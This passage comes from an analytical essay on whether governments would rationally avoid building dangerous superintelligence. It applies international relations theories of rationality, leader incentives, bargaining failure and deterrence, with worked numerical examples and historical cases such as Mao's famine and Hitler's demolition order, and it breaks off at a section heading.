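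All ten cases passed. The book also describes four failures, including the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Mearsheimer and Rosato say officials relied on discredited theories about spreading democracy by force, while Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld shut down discussion of what would happen after Baghdad fell. They conclude that most states are rational most of the time. But ten hand-picked cases cannot show how often states are rational, and the finding is less comforting than it sounds because several of the decisions that passed led to national ruin. Mearsheimer and Rosato accept that rational decisions can end badly. In Mearsheimer, Rosato and Yarhi-Milo (2023), *Thinking Like a State*, an exchange in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, they write that "rationality is no guarantee of peace".

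Reviewers mostly objected that the test is too easy to pass. Policymakers who share a theory from the start count as having deliberated, even if nobody argued. Doğan says the case studies are brief and use few primary sources. Gluck says nothing in the chapter on France before the Second World War rules out that Prime Minister Édouard Daladier and a few senior officials bullied the others into agreement. He concludes that the claim is not falsifiable, meaning the evidence offered could not have shown it to be wrong. A review from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, calls the credibility of a theory "a personal judgment call".

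The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo questions Mearsheimer and Rosato's claim that Russia's invasion of Ukraine was rational. Days before the invasion, President Vladimir Putin held a televised meeting of his Security Council at which every member agreed with him. Yarhi-Milo sees the meeting as a performance and asks what would count as constrained deliberation if this counted as free. She adds that American officials did argue before invading Iraq, including about how many troops to send. The historian Roberts (2023), by contrast, questions whether a dictator needs to deliberate with others to be rational. Stalin took in reports and outside views but deliberated mainly in his own head, and Roberts doubts that this alone made his foreign policy less rational than that of Leonid Brezhnev, who consulted his colleagues.

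The test excludes some decisions, but it is weak when applied to AI because the credible theories on Mearsheimer and Rosato's list are all theories of international politics. A cabinet could reason impeccably about the balance of power, debate the matter openly, and still be badly wrong about whether anyone could control the AI it was funding.

### Organisations and misperception

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), his study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison challenged the picture of the state as a single careful chooser and set out two other models. In the organisational model, a government is a collection of large bodies that follow established routines, and leaders can only partly redirect them. Allison used this model to explain why the Soviet missile sites in Cuba were so recognisable from the air, even though Moscow wanted them kept secret. The crews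 laid out the sites as they did at home and failed to camouflage them. This is easier to explain as the work of organisations following their routines than as the choice of a single planner who wanted secrecy.

Allison's other alternative, the bureaucratic politics model, explains policy as the result of bargaining among officials with different duties and interests. President Kennedy's advisers disagreed over whether to bomb the missile sites or blockade the island, and Allison traced the blockade to arguments and shifting alliances among them. Such bargaining can produce a policy that no participant would have chosen alone.

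Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, objected in 1972 that presidents choose their senior officials and can overrule them when they care enough about the result. On his view, bureaucracies have most freedom when the leader is not paying attention. This narrows Allison's challenge but does not remove it, because a leader who never thinks about AI could still end up with a dangerous programme through a series of routine approvals in which nobody with the authority to stop the programme was shown the overall risk.

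Robert Jervis examined leaders' beliefs in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Using diplomatic history and psychological experiments, he argued that leaders tend to fit new information into what they already believe, and that they see more planning and coordination in other governments' behaviour than there is. Jervis did not think the first habit was always irrational, since nobody can interpret evidence without some prior beliefs. It becomes a problem when leaders treat ambiguous evidence as confirmation and don't notice that it fits another explanation equally well.

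In the case of Iraq, for example, Yarhi-Milo reports that President George W. Bush's advisers did not consider all the other reasons Saddam Hussein might obstruct weapons inspectors if he had no weapons to hide. Jervis observed that intelligence analysts did try to see the situation as Saddam saw it, and so concluded that he had strong reasons to want such weapons. Attributing sensible motives to him helped produce the mistaken belief that he had them. A government that was neither stupid nor indifferent to survival could make a similar mistake about AI by taking the scattered projects of a rival's companies for a coordinated national plan.

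### Gambling to avoid a loss

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes an inconsistency in the choices themselves. In choices about hypothetical sums of money, their respondents avoided risk when they stood to gain and sought it when they stood to lose. 80 percent of them chose a certain 3,000 over an 80 percent chance of 4,000, although the gamble was worth 3,200 on average. When the sums were losses instead, 92 percent chose an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 over a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble would lose 3,200 on average.

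According to the theory, this happens because people judge outcomes as changes from a reference point, usually what they have or feel entitled to, and each further unit of gain or loss matters a little less than the one before. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a typical person values a gain of *x* at *x* to the power 0.88, and a loss of the same size at −2.25 times that amount.

Suppose a government must choose between a settlement that leaves it with 50 units of territory and a war that gives it a 48 percent chance of 100 units and a 52 percent chance of none. The war yields 48 units on average, so a government that maximised expected territory would settle. Under Tversky and Kahneman's formula, the choice depends on the baseline from which the government measures gains and losses.

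| Reference point | Value of settlement | Value of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units (anything kept is a gain) | 31.3 | 27.6 |
| 100 units (anything given up is a loss) | −70.4 | −67.3 |

A government that measures outcomes from zero settles, while one that regards all 100 units as rightfully its own goes to war, even though both face the same possible outcomes with the same probabilities. The first will fight only if its chance of victory is above 54 percent, while the second will fight at 46 percent. Prospect theory also holds that people distort probabilities, and including Tversky and Kahneman's estimates of that distortion changes the thresholds to roughly 71 and 36 percent.

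For AI, the theory's prediction depends on the leader's reference point. A leader satisfied with the present sees superintelligence as a gamble between a possible gain and a possible loss of everything, and the extra weight on losses makes that gamble look worse. A leader who believes that a rival is about to take the lead compares the gamble with what feels like a certain loss, and may accept odds that the satisfied leader would refuse, even if both have the same information about the technology.

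### From laboratories to governments

Most of these experiments test ordinary people with small or imaginary stakes. The political scientist Sidney Verba, whose early defence of rational models Kahler summarises, doubted that such findings apply to foreign policy. He also complained that psychologists and rationalists alike generalised too readily from individuals to whole organisations. Mearsheimer and Rosato agree that the stakes matter, because they expect people answering a survey for a small reward to choose more carelessly than leaders deciding whether their countrymen live or die.

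Some later research partly answers this. Yarhi-Milo describes experiments by Joshua Kertzer and colleagues in which online respondents made foreign policy decisions either alone or in groups. The groups were as prone to the classic biases as individuals were, and diverse groups did about as well as uniform ones. This counts against the expectation that deliberation removes individual error, though the respondents were still members of the public with nothing at risk. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon also ran a survey experiment with 89 current and former members of the Israeli parliament. How credible the politicians found various signals in a crisis varied with their foreign policy outlook, not with their political or military experience. This is better evidence about real decision-makers, but it concerns how they interpret an opponent's signals, not whether they gamble to avoid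 losses.

Historical evidence for loss-driven gambling is hard to interpret because researchers must work out the leader's reference point. If they infer it from the decision to gamble, the explanation is circular. Yarhi-Milo suggested that Putin may have accepted more risk in 2022 because he saw himself as losing, and Mearsheimer and Rosato replied that she had no evidence for it. Kahler complained in the abstract of his survey that psychological critics had not specified when distortions are most likely. Finding a bias also doesn't show that a decision was bad. Mercer, in *Rationality and Psychology in International Politics*, rejects the common belief that biases and emotion cause only mistakes. So the experiments give good reason to doubt that leaders, alone or in committee, are immune to the loss-frame effect, but they don't allow us to estimate how strongly it would affect a decision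 about national survival.

### Which kind of rationality the AI arguments need

The argument that governments will stop dangerous AI in time relies on the strongest assumptions about them. It assumes that they are thinly rational, that their beliefs follow the evidence without outside persuasion, and that they rank the lives of their people first. Most of the research on organisations and misperception suggests that we should not assume all three.

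The treaty argument needs the same ranking, but in the argument leaders can come to accurate beliefs through persuasion. Thin rationality is then nearly enough to make them want a ban. However, survival must mean the survival of people, because a government that would rather risk extinction than foreign domination could accept the evidence and still refuse to sign.

The race argument is strongest when survival means sovereignty, as it did for Waltz. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state unaware of the military advantage superintelligence might bring would have no motive to race. But a false belief in that advantage would motivate a government just as strongly as a true one. Defenders of the argument can therefore use it to predict a race between thinly rational states with poor information. To recommend racing, they have to show that the states' beliefs are correct, including any belief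 that the winner could control the superintelligence it built.

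## Do leaders share their people's interest in survival?

A government can reason well and still serve its leader at the country's expense. Citizens depend on leaders to keep them safe, but leaders also want to stay in power, and in many countries losing power can mean prison, exile or death. Political scientists call this a principal-agent problem, as when an owner (the principal) hires a manager (the agent) and can't see everything the manager does. Most of the time leaders and their countries have the same interests, since few leaders gain from ruling a ruined country. The claim that governments won't knowingly cause a catastrophe depends on how often those interests diverge, and on whether they could diverge over a danger as large as extinction.

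### Whom a leader has to please

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, sets out selectorate theory, which assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to keep power. The coalition may be about half the voters in a democracy, but it may be a few hundred officials and generals in a one-party state.

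The size of a leader's coalition affects how they spend the country's resources. Suppose a country has 1,000 inhabitants and its leader has 100 units of money to spend. The leader can buy a public good, such as flood defences, that is worth 1 unit to each inhabitant, or divide the money among the coalition's members. In a coalition of 10, each member would get 10 units, so they would prefer the payment. In a coalition of 500, each would get only 0.2 units, so they would prefer the flood defences. A selfish leader who wants to keep the coalition's support will therefore protect the public if the coalition is large but not if it is small.

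The theory also explains why supporters tolerate bad rule. If the coalition has 10 members drawn from a selectorate of 500, a supporter who helps overthrow the leader has only a 2 percent chance of a place in the next coalition, assuming the new leader picks members at random. Staying loyal is safer, even if the leader's policies are disastrous for everyone outside the coalition.

Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues reported that countries with larger coalitions provide more public goods. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the statistical method behind this result failed to control properly for democracy, and that most of the findings disappeared once they corrected it. The theory's proponents answered with new tests, and the effect of coalition size by itself remains in dispute. Still, protection from mass death is a public good, and a leader whose few supporters are safe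 plausibly loses less by failing to provide it.

### Why a losing leader may fight on

Neglect is one way a leader's interest can differ from the country's. Another is gambling for resurrection, in which a leader who would be ruined by even a moderate loss prefers to take a long shot at avoiding it. Economists used the phrase for the owners of failing banks, who could make reckless loans with their depositors' money because they had nothing left of their own to lose. George Downs and David Rocke applied it to war in 1994.

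Suppose a country is losing a war. Its leader can settle by giving up a province, or fight on with a 10 percent chance of victory and a 90 percent chance of total defeat. The leader expects to go to prison after either a settlement or a total defeat.

| Outcome | Value to the country | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Settle | −20 | −100 |
| Fight on and win (10 percent) | 10 | 0 |
| Fight on and lose (90 percent) | −100 | −100 |
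| Fight on, average | −89 | −90 |

Settling is far better for the country (−20 against −89), but the leader does slightly better by fighting on (−90 against −100). The leader could choose to fight on while understanding the odds perfectly and wishing the country no harm. An offer of safe exile would make settling the better choice for the leader too, if the leader valued exile at −80. Settling would also be better if the leader gave national losses only 15 percent of the weight of personal ones, because the harm to the country would then slightly outweigh the small chance of escaping prison.

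Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, tested this idea against what happened to leaders after wars. He distinguished leaders who stayed in power, those who only lost power, and those who also suffered exile, imprisonment or death. He also sorted governments into democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes. *War and Punishment*, his book of the same year, describes mixed regimes as governments in which several competing groups shut much of the population out of power.

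Only the leaders of mixed regimes were likely to lose power and be punished after a moderate defeat as well as a disastrous one. A democratic leader who accepts a moderate defeat may lose office but can usually expect a safe retirement. A dictator can often survive a moderate defeat by repressing opponents. The leader of a mixed regime has neither protection, and so has little reason to settle. Goemans found that wars with a losing mixed regime lasted longer than other wars and killed more soldiers on both sides. He argues that Germany's leaders raised their demands during the First World War as their prospects worsened, because they feared that a peace without gains would bring revolution.

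The finding complicates the common fear of dictators, since a secure dictator can end a losing war and expect to stay in power. It describes a pattern across regimes, and individual leaders may differ. A wish to hold on to power can also favour peace, as it did for Emperor Hirohito, who sought an end to the war in 1945 partly to preserve the imperial house. Wars can also last long because a country expects its enemy to grow stronger and break any agreement, a fear its citizens may share.

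Some leaders can also shift the blame. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the Decider's Dilemma*, found that wars ending in defeat were shorter when the losing side replaced its foreign minister, which suggests that a scapegoat can make it safer for a leader to stop fighting. Prorok (2013) argued that in civil wars, leaders whose followers and opponents held them responsible for the war had more reason to prolong it than leaders who could avoid responsibility. This suggests that a leader who has personally championed a dangerous AI project may find it harder to stop than a successor would.

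### The Great Leap Forward famine

In 1958, Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to rapidly industrialise China and collectivise its farms. Local officials competed to report enormous harvests, and the state took grain from villages based on those reports. The famine that followed is a strong test of whether leaders protect their populations, because no foreign enemy forced the policy on China and its government could have reversed it.

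Garnaut (2014), in *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine*, reviews estimates of the famine's death toll. In the 1980s, several groups of demographers used newly released Chinese census and mortality data to estimate 27 to 30 million excess deaths. The lowest estimate that Garnaut considers serious is 17 million, by the demographer Jiang Zhenghua, and the journalist Yang Jisheng endorsed a figure of 36 million. The encyclopedia entry *Great Leap Forward* gives a range of 15 to 55 million. The 1980s estimates amount to between 4 and 5 percent of China's population of about 650 million.

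Sun Jingxian, a mathematician, put the number below 2.5 million. He argued that migration between town and country had distorted the household registers, making living people appear to be missing. Garnaut rejects this because Sun ignored the censuses, fertility surveys and death rates the demographers relied on. Yang Songlin, a writer from the same neo-Maoist circle, noticed that the 1964 census recorded fewer people over 65 than the 1953 census, which is hard to reconcile with a small famine.

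Historians have good evidence that Mao knew people were starving before the famine reached its worst. Thomas Bernstein, in *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), shows that in late autumn 1958 Mao condemned officials for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest, and acknowledged that this had caused epidemics, starvation and deaths. He recognised that officials did this partly because they feared being labelled "rightists", or opponents of the Great Leap Forward. He demanded improvements but would not abandon the campaign.

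In July 1959 the party's leaders met at the mountain resort of Lushan. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, criticised the campaign in a private letter to Mao, and Mao turned the meeting against Peng. In Time's *No Dissent*, a participant recalls expecting the Central Committee to moderate the radical policies. Instead, Peng and his allies lost their posts. Teiwes and Sun, in *Lushan Conference, July–August 1959*, write that the meeting restored party unity entirely on Mao's terms, "with scant concern for the plight of China's masses".

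Mao then revived the Great Leap, began a harsh new campaign against rightists, and continued both into the spring of 1960. According to Bernstein, he brought back policies he had condemned and should have known that they would kill at least as many people as before. When he again expressed concern about the deaths that spring, he did not apply the pressure needed to stop them. The campaign against rightists also made it harder for Beijing to see the famine, because officials learned that reporting failure could end their careers.

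Whether Mao wanted people to die is a separate question. The most commonly cited evidence is his remark at a meeting in Shanghai on 25 March 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. O'Neill, in *A calamity made by man*, takes it as irrefutable proof that Mao condoned mass starvation. Critics of this reading say that Mao was using starvation as a metaphor for starting fewer industrial projects so that each would have enough resources. Scholars still dispute the remark's meaning, and the Wilson Center's *Mao Zedong's Remarks at the March 25, 1959, Meeting in Shanghai* introduces the record as a key document in debates about the Great Leap. The remark is therefore weak evidence that Mao intended to kill people.

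There is evidence apart from that remark that Mao knew about the famine. Radio Free Asia's *Mao’s Great Famine Reexamined* reports that the historian Frank Dikötter examined more than a thousand documents from across China and concluded that Mao knew about both the famine deaths and the violence against farmers who resisted. In *Tombstone*, a review for the London Review of Books, James C. Scott praises Dikötter's history but notes that much of Mao's exact role at each stage remains unclear from the available archives. Scott also describes how China exported farm produce at the height of the famine to pay for industrial investment.

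Selectorate theory helps to explain how this could happen. The peasants who starved had almost no influence over who ruled China, while Peng's criticism threatened Mao's authority among the people who did. Neither Mao nor most of the officials whose support he needed were in danger of starving. The famine shows a leadership's indifference to mass death in pursuit of other goals. However, it did not threaten to destroy the Chinese state or kill its rulers, so it does not show how they would have treated such a danger.

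### Hitler's demolition order

In March 1945 Adolf Hitler acted against his own people's interest in survival. Allied armies were already inside Germany when Albert Speer, his armaments minister, wrote to him that the economy would collapse within weeks and that the government should preserve what the population would need to live. On 19 March Hitler issued an order, later known as the Nero Decree, to destroy all transport, communications, industrial and supply facilities in Germany that the enemy might use.

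Speer wrote to Hitler on 29 March, repeating what he said Hitler had told him. By Speer's account, Hitler had said that if the war was lost, the German people were lost too, and that there was no need to consider what they would require for even the most basic existence. Hitler had also said that they had proved the weaker nation and that the good ones had already died. Historians know these words mainly through Speer, who had reasons to distance himself from Hitler. But Hitler's order survives, and carrying it out in full would have left millions of Germans without power, transport or food supplies.

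Goemans's theory does not obviously predict this, because Hitler was a dictator and not the leader of a mixed regime. But the theory assumes that a dictator can survive a moderate defeat, and that option was not open to Hitler, because the Allies demanded unconditional surrender and had promised to punish war criminals. He killed himself on 30 April. When he gave the order, he had little left to lose, and if Speer reported him accurately, he no longer wanted the population to outlive his defeat.

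The order largely failed in industry, though the army blew up a great many bridges. Speer travelled through western Germany and urged army commanders, regional party leaders and factory managers not to carry it out. On 30 March he persuaded Hitler to sign new instructions that put Speer's ministry in charge and allowed it to disable factories temporarily instead of destroying them. Many managers and local officials needed no persuading, since they expected to live in Germany after the war.

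Speer used this episode in his own favor at his Nuremberg trial and in his memoirs, and later historians have been suspicious of his account. In 2003 Heinrich Schwendemann drew attention to a memorandum of 18 March 1945 in which Speer proposed drastic measures to hold the Rhine and the Oder. Speer was therefore saving factories and trying to prolong the war within the same few days. Nobody around Hitler stopped the fighting, and by Rüdiger Overmans's estimate nearly 300,000 German servicemen were dying each month.

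Subordinates may thus refuse to carry out a leader's order for national ruin. But this safeguard worked against Hitler under favourable conditions. His order needed the cooperation of thousands of people, who could see the damage it would do and had good reason to think he would soon be unable to punish them. An AI project might lack all of these conditions, because the engineers who ran a dangerous system would probably be told that it would succeed, and those who refused could expect the government to survive and replace them.

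### When the danger would kill the leader too

The best argument that leaders and populations have the same interest in AI safety is that uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten even a secure leader who can expect a comfortable old age. By contrast, famine did not threaten Mao, and Hitler expected to die whatever happened to Germany. A ruler can keep food for supporters during a famine but cannot protect them from an AI system that kills everyone. In selectorate theory's terms, avoiding extinction is a public good that even the smallest ruling coalition needs.

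Although the argument shows that a leader and a citizen have the same thing to fear, they may have very different things to gain. Suppose both value extinction at −100 and put its probability at 5 percent if superintelligence is built. The citizen expects a safe superintelligence to be worth 2, through better medicine and a higher income, while the leader expects it to be worth 10. Building it is then worth 0.95 × 2 − 5 = −3.1 to the citizen and 0.95 × 10 − 5 = 4.5 to the leader. The citizen would accept a risk of up to about 2 percent, and the leader up to about 9 percent.

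Unchecked power is the most obvious source of such a private gain. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to defeat any foreign military would give the few people who controlled it a similar advantage over everyone else in their own country, making a successful coup much more likely. They add that soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but a superintelligence would provide the same protection only if it followed constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. They mean this as a warning to democracies against racing, but a ruler who wanted to escape elections, courts or rivals might see it as a reason to race.

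Another possible gain is a longer life, which would matter most to old leaders. At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, a live microphone picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both then 72, discussing organ transplants and the possibility of people living to 150. Suppose a leader expects to live another 12 years but thinks superintelligence would give them 60 more years if it did not kill everyone. If this leader cared only about the expected number of years, building it would be worthwhile at any risk of death below 80 percent. A 20-year pause to make the technology safer might suit most of the population, but the leader would probably die before it ended.

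That calculation is deliberately crude. Most people care about their children and about what they leave behind, and neither man connected his hopes for a long life with AI. There is little evidence that heads of government consider life extension when they make AI policy. That could change if they started to take superintelligence seriously, because a leader who believes a machine could end all human life may also believe it could cure ageing.

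The incentive to gamble is strongest for a leader whose position is already desperate. If a coup or foreign conquest would probably end in the leader's execution, extinction adds nothing to the leader's personal loss, but it kills everyone else in the country too. The leader's interests therefore differ from the country's even though both are in danger, which is also why a losing leader may fight on. Such a leader could still be restrained by concern for other people, but not by fear of death. Fidel Castro's letter to Nikita Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis also suggests that some leaders do not put personal survival first.

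Private interests can also favour restraint. Katzke and Futerman point out that control might fall to a company, a project leader or a part of the security services, and a president who expected that would have a selfish reason to stop the project. The generals and officials who support a leader would have one too, because a superintelligence that could run the army and the administration would let the leader govern without them. They would have to act before the system worked, while the leader still needed their cooperation to build it.

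## How can it be rational to risk one's own destruction?

A leader who expects to lose everything may risk the whole country, but a government doesn't have to be desperate or selfish to risk destruction. It may believe that every alternative is more dangerous, or that it can't trust a rival to keep a bargain. It may want to frighten an opponent with a danger they both face, or need to make a threat that would be senseless to carry out.

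### Choosing the smaller danger

Katzke and Futerman give an example of a government that puts survival first and knowingly endangers humanity. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build its own superintelligence and either lose control of it or gain a decisive military advantage. The United States considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds the system to reduce its chance of the worst outcome from 20 percent to 10 percent.

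This conclusion depends on treating defeat as no better than extinction. But most people survive when their country loses a war, and some defeated countries recover. Suppose instead that defeat is only a fraction *d* as bad as extinction, and that a Chinese system would also escape control 10 percent of the time. If extinction counts as a loss of 1, holding back has an expected loss of

0.20 × (0.10 + 0.90 × *d*) = 0.02 + 0.18 × *d*,

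while building has an expected loss of 0.10. Building is better only if *d* is above about 0.44. A government that thought foreign domination half as bad as extinction would build, and one that thought it a third as bad would hold back.

Facts about the technology can't settle what *d* should be. The physicist Arthur Compton put it very low. When he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said that slavery under the Nazis would be better than a chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Katzke and Futerman call his position extreme. By contrast, anyone who sincerely believed "Better dead than Red" would put *d* above 1.

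Even if *d* is small because a government doesn't much fear foreign rule, it can still be rational for that government to build if it thinks it would be more careful than its rival. If the United States expected a Chinese system to escape control half the time, the expected loss from holding back would be 0.10 + 0.10 × *d*, which is greater than the expected loss from building for any *d* above zero. The rival might also build because it thinks it would be the more careful of the two.

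The example's most important omission is that holding back may change what the rival does. If China could see that the United States had stopped, and this cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20 to 10 percent, holding back would be no worse than building, even if defeat were as bad as extinction. American restraint could also raise that chance, if China saw an opportunity to take the lead. The 20 percent therefore depends partly on the American decision, and a government that treats it as fixed may wrongly conclude that it should race.

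The example also leaves out the risk that an American project would provoke an attack. If the project added a 5 percent chance of a war as bad as defeat, *d* would have to be above about 0.62 to justify building. The government in the example can also only build or abstain. A real one could spend another year working on methods of control before deciding.

### Bargains that rational states can't make

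War presents a similar puzzle, because both sides usually know that it will harm them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational states don't agree on a settlement that would spare them that harm. He imagines two states that can either agree on how to divide $100 or fight, at a cost of $20 each, for an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, minus $20), so both would do better with any split that gives each side more than $30. A state's expectation of gaining from a war is not enough to explain why it fought, because it could usually have gained more by bargaining.

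Fearon found two convincing reasons why the bargaining might fail. One is private information, which states have an incentive to misrepresent. If both states in the example are sure they would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could correct this by telling each other what they know, but each gets a better deal by appearing stronger than it is, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

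Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, for example, Russia's leaders were almost certain their army could defeat Japan. Japan's chief of staff estimated the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. The Japanese had excellent intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much recent reforms had improved their own army. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about their strength, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. Russia refused to compromise, largely because it did not believe Japan would dare to fight.

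Fearon admitted a weakness in this explanation. If private information about military strength often caused wars, leaders should sometimes become less confident of victory when an opponent refuses to back down. He knew of no clear case of this. Leaders change their minds about how willing an opponent is to fight, but disagreements about who would win may come more from the errors of judgement that Jervis described.

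Fearon's other reason is a commitment problem, in which both states know of a bargain they would prefer to war, but one of them would later have an incentive to break it. A simplified version of his model shows how this can lead to preventive war. Suppose a declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning a war today, but only a 20 percent chance next year, when its rival's new weapons will be ready. The states are again dividing $100, war again costs each of them $20, and either can demand a new division next year.

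Attacking now is worth $50 to the declining state (70 minus 20). Attacking next year would be worth nothing (20 minus 20), so the rival could then take almost everything without a fight. The rival would promise the declining state $55 to prevent a war today, since it would keep $45 and fighting now is worth only $10 to it. But the rival would have no reason to honour that promise next year, and the declining state knows this. So the declining state attacks, even though neither side is mistaken about the other's strength or intentions.

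In this model, the declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, even if it doesn't fear invasion. Fearon thinks fear of such a peace made Germany's leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, as they watched Russian power grow. He doesn't think this fear alone caused the war, because the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

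A large advantage from striking first creates a related problem. If whichever state attacks first has an 80 percent chance of winning the $100, attacking first is worth $60 to each, and no division gives both that much. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars by itself, since European leaders before 1914 strongly believed in the advantage of striking first but had kept the peace for years with the same weapons. Powell (2006) traces both problems to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power.

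Superintelligence could be an extreme shift of this kind. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, uses Fearon's two reasons, especially commitment problems, to argue that there is a significant risk of war before any state builds it. A leading state could promise never to use its system against anyone, but nobody could enforce the promise afterwards. Katzke and Futerman think an adversary with nuclear weapons might attack the leading state's project with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping the fighting would stay limited because neither side wants a nuclear war.

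The adversary could reasonably act on that hope despite a serious risk of national destruction. Suppose it values permanent subjection at −100 and nuclear war at −500, and is sure that an attack would stop the project. It should then attack as long as the chance of nuclear war is below 20 percent, even though it considers nuclear war five times worse than subjection.

Fearon's model also suggests that the stronger state can avoid an attack by giving away or limiting the source of its growing strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let their rivals gain territory in compensation. With AI, the leading state might have to share its technology or stop short of superintelligence, giving up some of the advantage it was racing for.

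The case for a peaceful bargain depends partly on Fearon's assumption that leaders don't enjoy risk. He compares a leader who enjoys risk to a compulsive gambler, who keeps accepting gambles until the state is gone, and suggests Hitler as a possible example. The experiments behind prospect theory cast some doubt on Fearon's assumption for leaders who think they are losing.

### Threats that leave something to chance

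A nuclear power can't easily use its weapons to win a minor dispute, because its opponent won't believe that it would start a suicidal war over one. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) proposed a solution. A state that can't credibly threaten certain disaster can instead create some risk of disaster and leave the result partly to chance. Schelling's example is two people in a rowing boat. If one says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other won't believe it. But if the first person starts rocking the boat, it might tip over even if neither of them wants it to.

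The threat works only if the person making it has partly lost control. If a government says it might go to war depending on how it feels at the time, its opponent may guess that it will choose not to. Schelling therefore describes the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery. A leader who steps onto it might fall despite every effort not to, and drag the opponent down too. He rejects the usual picture of a cliff edge where a leader can stand safely and decide whether to jump.

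In a crisis, the danger can come from a false alarm, a misunderstood order or an officer who acts alone. Schelling also thought that no government fully controls its own decisions. A decision may depend on who is in the room, which studies they have finished and how forcefully someone argues. He believed that sending American troops to Lebanon in 1958 worked because it was risky. The American blockade of Cuba in 1962 is a more famous case.

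Some arithmetic shows why a government might accept such a risk. Suppose that winning a dispute is worth 10 to it, conceding is worth −10 and a nuclear war is worth −1,000. If the opponent is sure to give way unless war breaks out first, and *r* is the chance of war, standing firm is worth

10 × (1 − *r*) − 1,000 × *r*.

Standing firm is better than conceding as long as *r* is below 20/1,010, or about 2 percent. At a 1 percent risk, standing firm is worth −0.1, and at 3 percent it is worth −20.3. If the opponent would give way only half the time, and the government would otherwise have to concede, the limit falls to 1 percent.

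The opponent can do the same calculation. If it values conceding at −50 and every other outcome as the first government does, it will stand firm up to a risk of about 6 percent. A 4 percent risk would then make the first government give way but not the second. So every government has a reason to act as though defeat would be unbearable, which is one of the incentives to misrepresent that Fearon describes. If both sides do this convincingly, neither can tell when the other is close to its limit, and the risk may rise above what either would have accepted at the start.

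Repeating the gamble makes war much more likely. A government that faces 35 independent crises, each with a 2 percent chance of war, has only a 49 percent chance of avoiding war (0.98^35). Each decision to stand firm may look sensible even though the combined risk is this high. Surviving several crises can also make leaders overconfident, though Schelling points out that surviving one round of Russian roulette is no reason to decide that the game is safe.

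An AI race fits his account only in part. Racing can expose both sides to a shared danger, but brinkmanship also requires that the danger end when one side gives way, as it does when the other person in the boat starts to row. If China abandoned an AI race, the United States might carry on and build superintelligence, leaving China exposed to the risk that the Americans would lose control of it. Racing makes more sense as brinkmanship if the aim is to force a rival to agree that both will stop.

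### Threats it would be irrational to carry out

Nuclear deterrence also relies on a threat to retaliate deliberately. But once an enemy has destroyed a country, retaliation can't bring it back. Vorobej (2010), in *Gauthier on Deterrence*, sets out the problem for states that act only to get the results they prefer. Suppose that a country loses 100 if an enemy attacks it and 110 if it then retaliates, because retaliation brings more fallout and further attacks. Without a sincere intention to retaliate, the country faces a 20 percent chance of attack and an expected loss of 20. With that intention, the chance falls to 1 percent and the expected loss to 1.1. The country should therefore want to have the intention, even though carrying it out after an attack would make things worse.

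In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) examines a moral version of this problem. He imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. The nation also knows that retaliation would be wrong, since it would kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to end the human race. Kavka concludes that it could be right for the nation to form the intention even though it would be wrong to act on it.

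Kavka also concludes that a fully rational and moral person couldn't form this intention, because nobody can rationally intend to do something while recognising conclusive reasons not to do it. To form it, such a person would have to try to become worse, perhaps by learning to care more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka notes that strategists had also considered giving control of the weapons to people who badly wanted to punish an attacker, or to a machine that would do it automatically.

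Kavka's original account required only that the threatened harm be no greater than, or roughly similar to, the harm it was meant to prevent. His later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, also considers how likely each harm is. This matters because even a very effective threat is not worth making if its failure would be terrible enough.

Philosophers have disagreed about whether threatening to retaliate and actually retaliating need separate justifications. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, explains that Kavka and David Lewis treated the two separately. David Gauthier argued that if making the threat is rational, carrying it out needs no further justification, and Dworkin took a similar position on moral permissibility. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, discusses the opposing charge that anyone truly prepared to retaliate must be failing to see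 that retaliation would be irrational. Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, mostly agreed with Kavka but added that forming the intention could be wrong for other reasons, such as being too risky or unlikely to work.

Gauthier's position is hard to accept once deterrence has failed, when it would justify killing millions of people to carry out a threat that no longer protects anyone. But an enemy planning an attack has to predict what the survivors would do, and it can't count on them to be rational. That uncertainty may be enough to deter the enemy, so a country can benefit from the possibility that its leaders would act irrationally.

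### The doomsday machine and Perimeter

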